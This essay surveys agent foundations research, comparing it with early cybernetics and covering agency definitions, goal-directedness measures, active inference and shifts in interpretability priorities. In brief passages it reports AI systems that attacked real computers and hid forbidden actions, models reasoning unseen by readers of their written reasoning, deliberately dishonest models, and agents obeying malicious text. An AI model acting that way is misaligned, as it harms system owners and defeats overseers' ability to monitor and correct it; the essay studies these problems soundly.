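Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. Its researchers ask what an agent is, how it can reason about a world that contains it, and whether its goals would survive changes to itself. They also ask whether a capable agent would let people correct it. Wiener raised a similar doubt when he compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of less intelligent Romans and wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Researchers in agent foundations hope that a general theory would apply to agents more capable than any engineers have tested.

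Few people work on agent theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, where much of the programme began, parted with its agent foundations team in 2024. According to a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, one surviving group, now called Dovetail, had about two full-time researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, in which companies adjust a model's behaviour through further training. These figures show little beyond the difference in scale, because they compare one small group with a whole industry's main method, and Arb spent only about two hours on each entry.

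Agent theory has had some uptake at Google DeepMind. Arb Research lists a Causal Incentives Working Group among the company's safety teams, and Jonathan Richens, who worked on the world-model theorem, among its safety researchers. Colleagues of his have also worked on how to tell when a system has a goal, a question the 1943 paper left open.

### Swapping the wires

In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, Richens among them, proposed a definition of an agent that an experimenter can apply. An agent is a system that would change its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. For example, suppose that a switch heats a room when it is up and cools the room when it is down. The experimenter swaps the wires and waits to see what each controller does when the room is cold:

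| Controller | Before the swap | After the swap | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | up | up, and the room gets colder | no |
| Ashby's homeostat | up | down, after some failed settings | yes |
| Tenant | up | down | yes |

This answers Bedau's objection that a pendulum returns to its resting place as reliably as a servomechanism does. The pendulum would swing the same way whether an experimenter connected it to a heater, a cooler or a bell, so it is not an agent. The weathering of rocks that steadies the Earth's climate is not an agent either.

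The thermostat also fails, but its designer would have connected it the other way round if the wires had been different. An investigator who counts the designer as part of the system would therefore say that it passes. With a neural network, the investigator must similarly choose whether to count the training process, which might have adapted to the swap even if the finished network does not.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues published a measure of degree in 2024, which scores a system by how well a goal predicts its behaviour. Imagine two forecasters watching a controller that can see the temperature and has two possible moves. One gives each move an even chance. The other assumes that the controller is trying to keep the room comfortable, and that it makes the right move a fraction *p* of the time, as it in fact does. The measure is the average number of bits per move by which the second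 forecaster does better:

goal-directedness = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A controller that is right 50% of the time scores 0 bits, one that is right 75% of the time scores 0.19, one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.53, and one that is always right scores 1.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow asked only whether an observer may interpret behaviour as directed to a goal. The 2024 measure gives a number for how goal-directed the behaviour is. Unlike the 1943 definition, it can give a partial score to a system that often misses its goal.

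The measure still gives a pendulum a full score if each swing is treated as a choice. It also cannot distinguish between two goals that require the same actions. If a thermostat's thermometer is sometimes wrong, the thermostat scores 1 bit for controlling the thermometer reading and 1 bit for controlling the room temperature, because the forecaster takes into account what information the thermostat has. This avoids penalizing the thermostat for its faulty thermometer, but the owner still wants the room itself to be at the right temperature.

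*Reframing AI Loss of Control* separates whoever sets a goal from the system that pursues it. It defines a goal as a set of desired states of the world, and control as the ability to set such goals and reliably achieve them. By this account, the navy sets the goal and the torpedo pursues it, which is close to Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and serving one. These definitions are clear enough for discussing how people lose control, but they do not explain what makes a state "desired".

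### Old ideas under new names

Agent foundations covers much the same range of subjects as early cybernetics. In *Intuitions towards a theory of agent foundations*, Zyan (2026) wants a theory of how cells, people and societies maintain themselves, and of why agents so often combine into larger ones. The Macy group would have recognised these questions. However, this is an informal post by a programmer who calls the ideas rough, and it cannot be taken to represent the field.

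Agent theory takes most of its mathematics from other fields, including probability, information theory and the study of cause and effect. Some of its concepts also seem to have originated in other fields. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AIs, told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that alignment researchers had reinvented ideas from neuroscience and given them different names. Wiener made the same complaint about the sciences of the 1940s.

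Researchers are also running few experiments on what an AI agent would try to preserve, according to Gorbachev (2026) in *Compound Agents Agenda*, although some theory exists. Gorbachev points out that an agent today may consist of a model, the software around it and a record of its past interactions, so it is unclear which of these it would protect. The question matters because an agent that protects its weights would behave differently from one that protects its memory when someone replaced the model.

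Several writers have connected ideas from cybernetics and AI alignment. *The Teleological Mechanism*, another LessWrong post, applies the 1943 classification to AI and defines caring about something as active, purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. Its writer proposes to recognise purpose by a fall in entropy, but this criterion needs more work because the furnace that always overheats its room would meet it. When a reader asked how to separate a living system from its surroundings, the writer replied that purpose determines where to draw the boundary, which is the same circularity von Foerster had encountered.

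These posts compare ideas but don't discuss whether the two fields might end up the same way. The inference that they might is fairly weak because it rests on one earlier case.

### Better placed than Wiener

Alignment has a narrower practical aim than cybernetics had. A theory of agents is useful for alignment if it helps people predict or correct the behaviour of capable AI systems, whether or not it also explains cells and governments. Researchers who forget this can spread their work across as many subjects as the cyberneticians did, but the narrower aim gives them a reason to stop that Wiener's followers lacked.

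The theorems are also sharper. Researchers showed in the 1970s and 1990s that an agent can act optimally by tracking its beliefs about a partly hidden world. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, stresses that such results prove only that this design is sufficient, and that a different one might do equally well. He asks which internal structures competence requires. He traces the question to Conant and Ashby, and takes inspiration from Richens and colleagues' world-model theorem.

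The biggest difference from Wiener's time is that researchers now have artificial agents to experiment on. Wiener and Rosenblueth had to infer a feedback loop from the twitching of a cat's muscle. An AI researcher can copy an agent, give each copy the same task, change one thing and read every number inside the network. The agents also misbehave in ways that need explaining. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions AI systems that attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

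Being able to study agents does not show that "agent" is the right category. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether agency is a good way to think abstractly about AI, and whether researchers move too easily between imagined superintelligence and present language models. Okasha had a similar doubt about goal-directed processes in biology. If a language model, a trading program and a robot have little in common except being called agents, a theorem that covers all three will probably be too weak to help with any of them.

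### Active inference: acting to make predictions true

Active inference is probably the most ambitious current theory of agency. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed it from the idea that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and passes on mainly the errors. A brain can reduce an error by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. Someone who predicts that she will soon be holding a cup of tea can make the prediction come true by reaching for the cup.

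Body temperature shows how active inference represents goals. If a person expects the air outside to be 20 degrees and feels 10, she revises her expectation. But if her brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and her body is at 36, the brain must not revise its prediction, because she would then get colder without doing anything about it. Active inference calls the 37 a fixed prior, an expectation set by evolution that evidence does not change. With the prediction fixed, she can remove the error only by acting, such as by shivering or putting on a coat, and the equation for that is ordinary negative feedback with a set point of 37. The theory adds an account of planning, in which the brain infers what the muscles would most likely be doing now if the person were soon going to be holding a cup.

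Kulveit accepts that without fixed priors, such a system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. The priors therefore explain most of what a particular creature wants, and the equations do not supply them. A theorist can explain why one man stays at home and another climbs mountains by choosing, afterwards, expectations that fit what each man did. For tightly controlled quantities such as temperature, though, a physiologist can measure the setting in advance, so the theory makes definite predictions, many of which engineers' feedback theory also makes.

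Filan raised an objection that the torpedo designers would have recognized. If a person is trying to make her visual field contain a cup, why doesn't she look at a picture of one? Kulveit thinks the same mathematics can describe both seeing and reaching. But someone has to supply the theory with a prediction about the cup itself, or about its weight and warmth.

Kulveit is sympathetic to the theory but cautious. He says that neuroscientists largely accept its account of perception but disagree about extending it to action. He adds that they may be asking too much of the theory when they try to apply it to all living things. He compares the unfinished theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, which is generous, because physicists could already calculate the spectrum of hydrogen by 1926.

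The theory has produced at least one interesting conjecture about AI. In a 2023 paper, Kulveit and colleagues observed that language models predict their inputs much as an active inference system would, but lack a fast loop between acting and perceiving the result. They suggested that closing the loop might make models more self-aware and give them a drive to change the world to fit their predictions. Many agents now see the result of an action within seconds, although their weights usually stay fixed while they work. To test for the drive, a researcher could let agents choose between two equally rewarding environments, one more predictable than the other, and see whether agents trained with more of this feedback choose the predictable one more often. If they didn't, that would count against the conjecture about a drive.

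### Agent Cybernetics: six laws, no experiments

Wang and colleagues proposed in May 2026 to bring back cybernetics under its own name. They argue that engineers have assembled AI agents by trial and error, and that six cybernetic ideas would give the work a scientific basis. Each idea becomes a design principle, and most of the resulting advice is concrete enough to imply an experiment:

| Cybernetic idea | Advice for an AI agent | What should happen if the advice is right |
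|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Explain why a test failed before editing the code again | It repairs more faults |
| Requisite variety | Have enough tools, and distinguish enough situations | It stops failing where a tool was missing |
| Homeostasis | Restate the original task every 20 to 50 steps | It strays less from the task |
| Black box | Try harmless commands before risky ones | It does less damage in unfamiliar systems |
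| Second-order cybernetics | Watch its own record of actions for repetition | It spends less time stuck |
| Channel capacity | Keep useful summaries instead of the full record | It chooses better next steps |

The last column is an inference from the advice, since Wang and colleagues report no experiments. They correctly call their recommendations falsifiable, since anyone with a coding agent could test the first in an afternoon. But the laws inspire the recommendations without strictly implying them, so if restating the task made no difference, an engineer would drop the advice and nobody would conclude that homeostasis was false.

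Wang and colleagues also consider the objection that engineers already do much of this. They reply that this supports their case, because cybernetics explains why the existing methods work. But explaining a practice after the fact is weak support. They also claim that monitoring an agent's own behaviour is the most valuable and cheapest improvement available in coding, computer use and automated research. This claim is riskier, because a fair trial against the other five principles could prove it wrong.

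One such monitor measures the variety of a research agent's searches. Eight identical searches have an entropy of 0 bits and eight different ones have 3, so a low figure is a sign that the agent is repeating itself. An agent that rewords a single question eight times also scores 3 bits, unless the monitor counts the rewordings as the same search. The tool is modest, but its flaw is obvious and fixable, which makes it a more promising use of second-order cybernetics than most of what von Foerster's followers attempted.

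The proposal helps less with purpose. It would remind a drifting agent of its original instructions, but a reminder would not have helped the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, whose instructions to his machine were already clear. Wang and colleagues do argue that when people train an agent with a reward model, a second system that scores its behaviour, the reward model's accuracy limits how far the agent can improve. They expect more benefit from improving the reward model than from equal effort spent enlarging the agent, a prediction that bears directly on Wiener's problem.

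### One hard problem, or useful parts

The decline of cybernetics supports two conflicting pieces of advice. One is to find a core problem early, with a test that outsiders accept, as information theory did. The other is to stop worrying about the field's survival and let other fields take whatever is useful.

A good core problem for agent foundations would be to work out what a capable agent is trying to do before it does it. Researchers can test methods for this by training a model to pursue a known objective and asking someone else to find it. Much of the material for such a test exists, since Arb Research lists recent work on getting models to report hidden objectives and on detecting lies in a range of deliberately dishonest models. A method from agent theory would have to find the objective more reliably than questioning the model or watching it work. If none did after several years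 of trying, that would be important evidence that agent theory doesn't help with this problem.

Testing a theory early also carries a risk, as Wiener's choice of mean-square error showed. Theorists who choose a test because it is easy with today's models might solve a problem that does not matter for tomorrow's. The Camp Davis flights are also a reason not to give up on a theory after one failure, since the mathematics that failed there was useful almost everywhere else. It makes sense to drop an application soon after it fails a test, but to take longer before abandoning the theory behind it.

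Interpretability, a neighbouring field that studies what happens inside neural networks, is facing this choice now. For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to explain those mechanisms completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved toward work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss a problem. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. The team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding its causes, while continuing some basic science.

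Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment. So two leading teams have taken the second piece of advice, at least for now. Both work for companies with urgent problems, so their decisions are better evidence about what is needed soon than about what is possible.

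Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies neural networks, thinks the prospects for fully understanding them have improved. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits an early image model in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that after ordinary design changes, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds for the behaviour of large language models, teams that gave up on a complete explanation may have done so just as it was becoming possible. Researchers would still have to work out what the whole system is aiming at from what each neuron responds to.

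Computer science may already have begun to absorb agent theory. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) proposes treating agency as a basic concept alongside the process, the standard notion of a running program. He writes that a process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal. He sees agents that waste resources or obey malicious text as symptoms of missing concepts, and wants new work on oversight and correctness. If computer scientists take this up, ideas from agent theory could reach far more engineers than they would through a small separate field, which alignment does not need for its own sake.

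The fields that grew out of cybernetics took its methods for pursuing a goal and treated the goal as given. Alignment researchers can't do that, because a trained agent may pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. If other fields absorb agent theory in the same way, they will probably take the planning methods and world models first. Someone would still have to work on how to tell which goal an agent has. This need is the best argument for keeping a few people on agent foundations while most alignment work goes into nearer-term tools.
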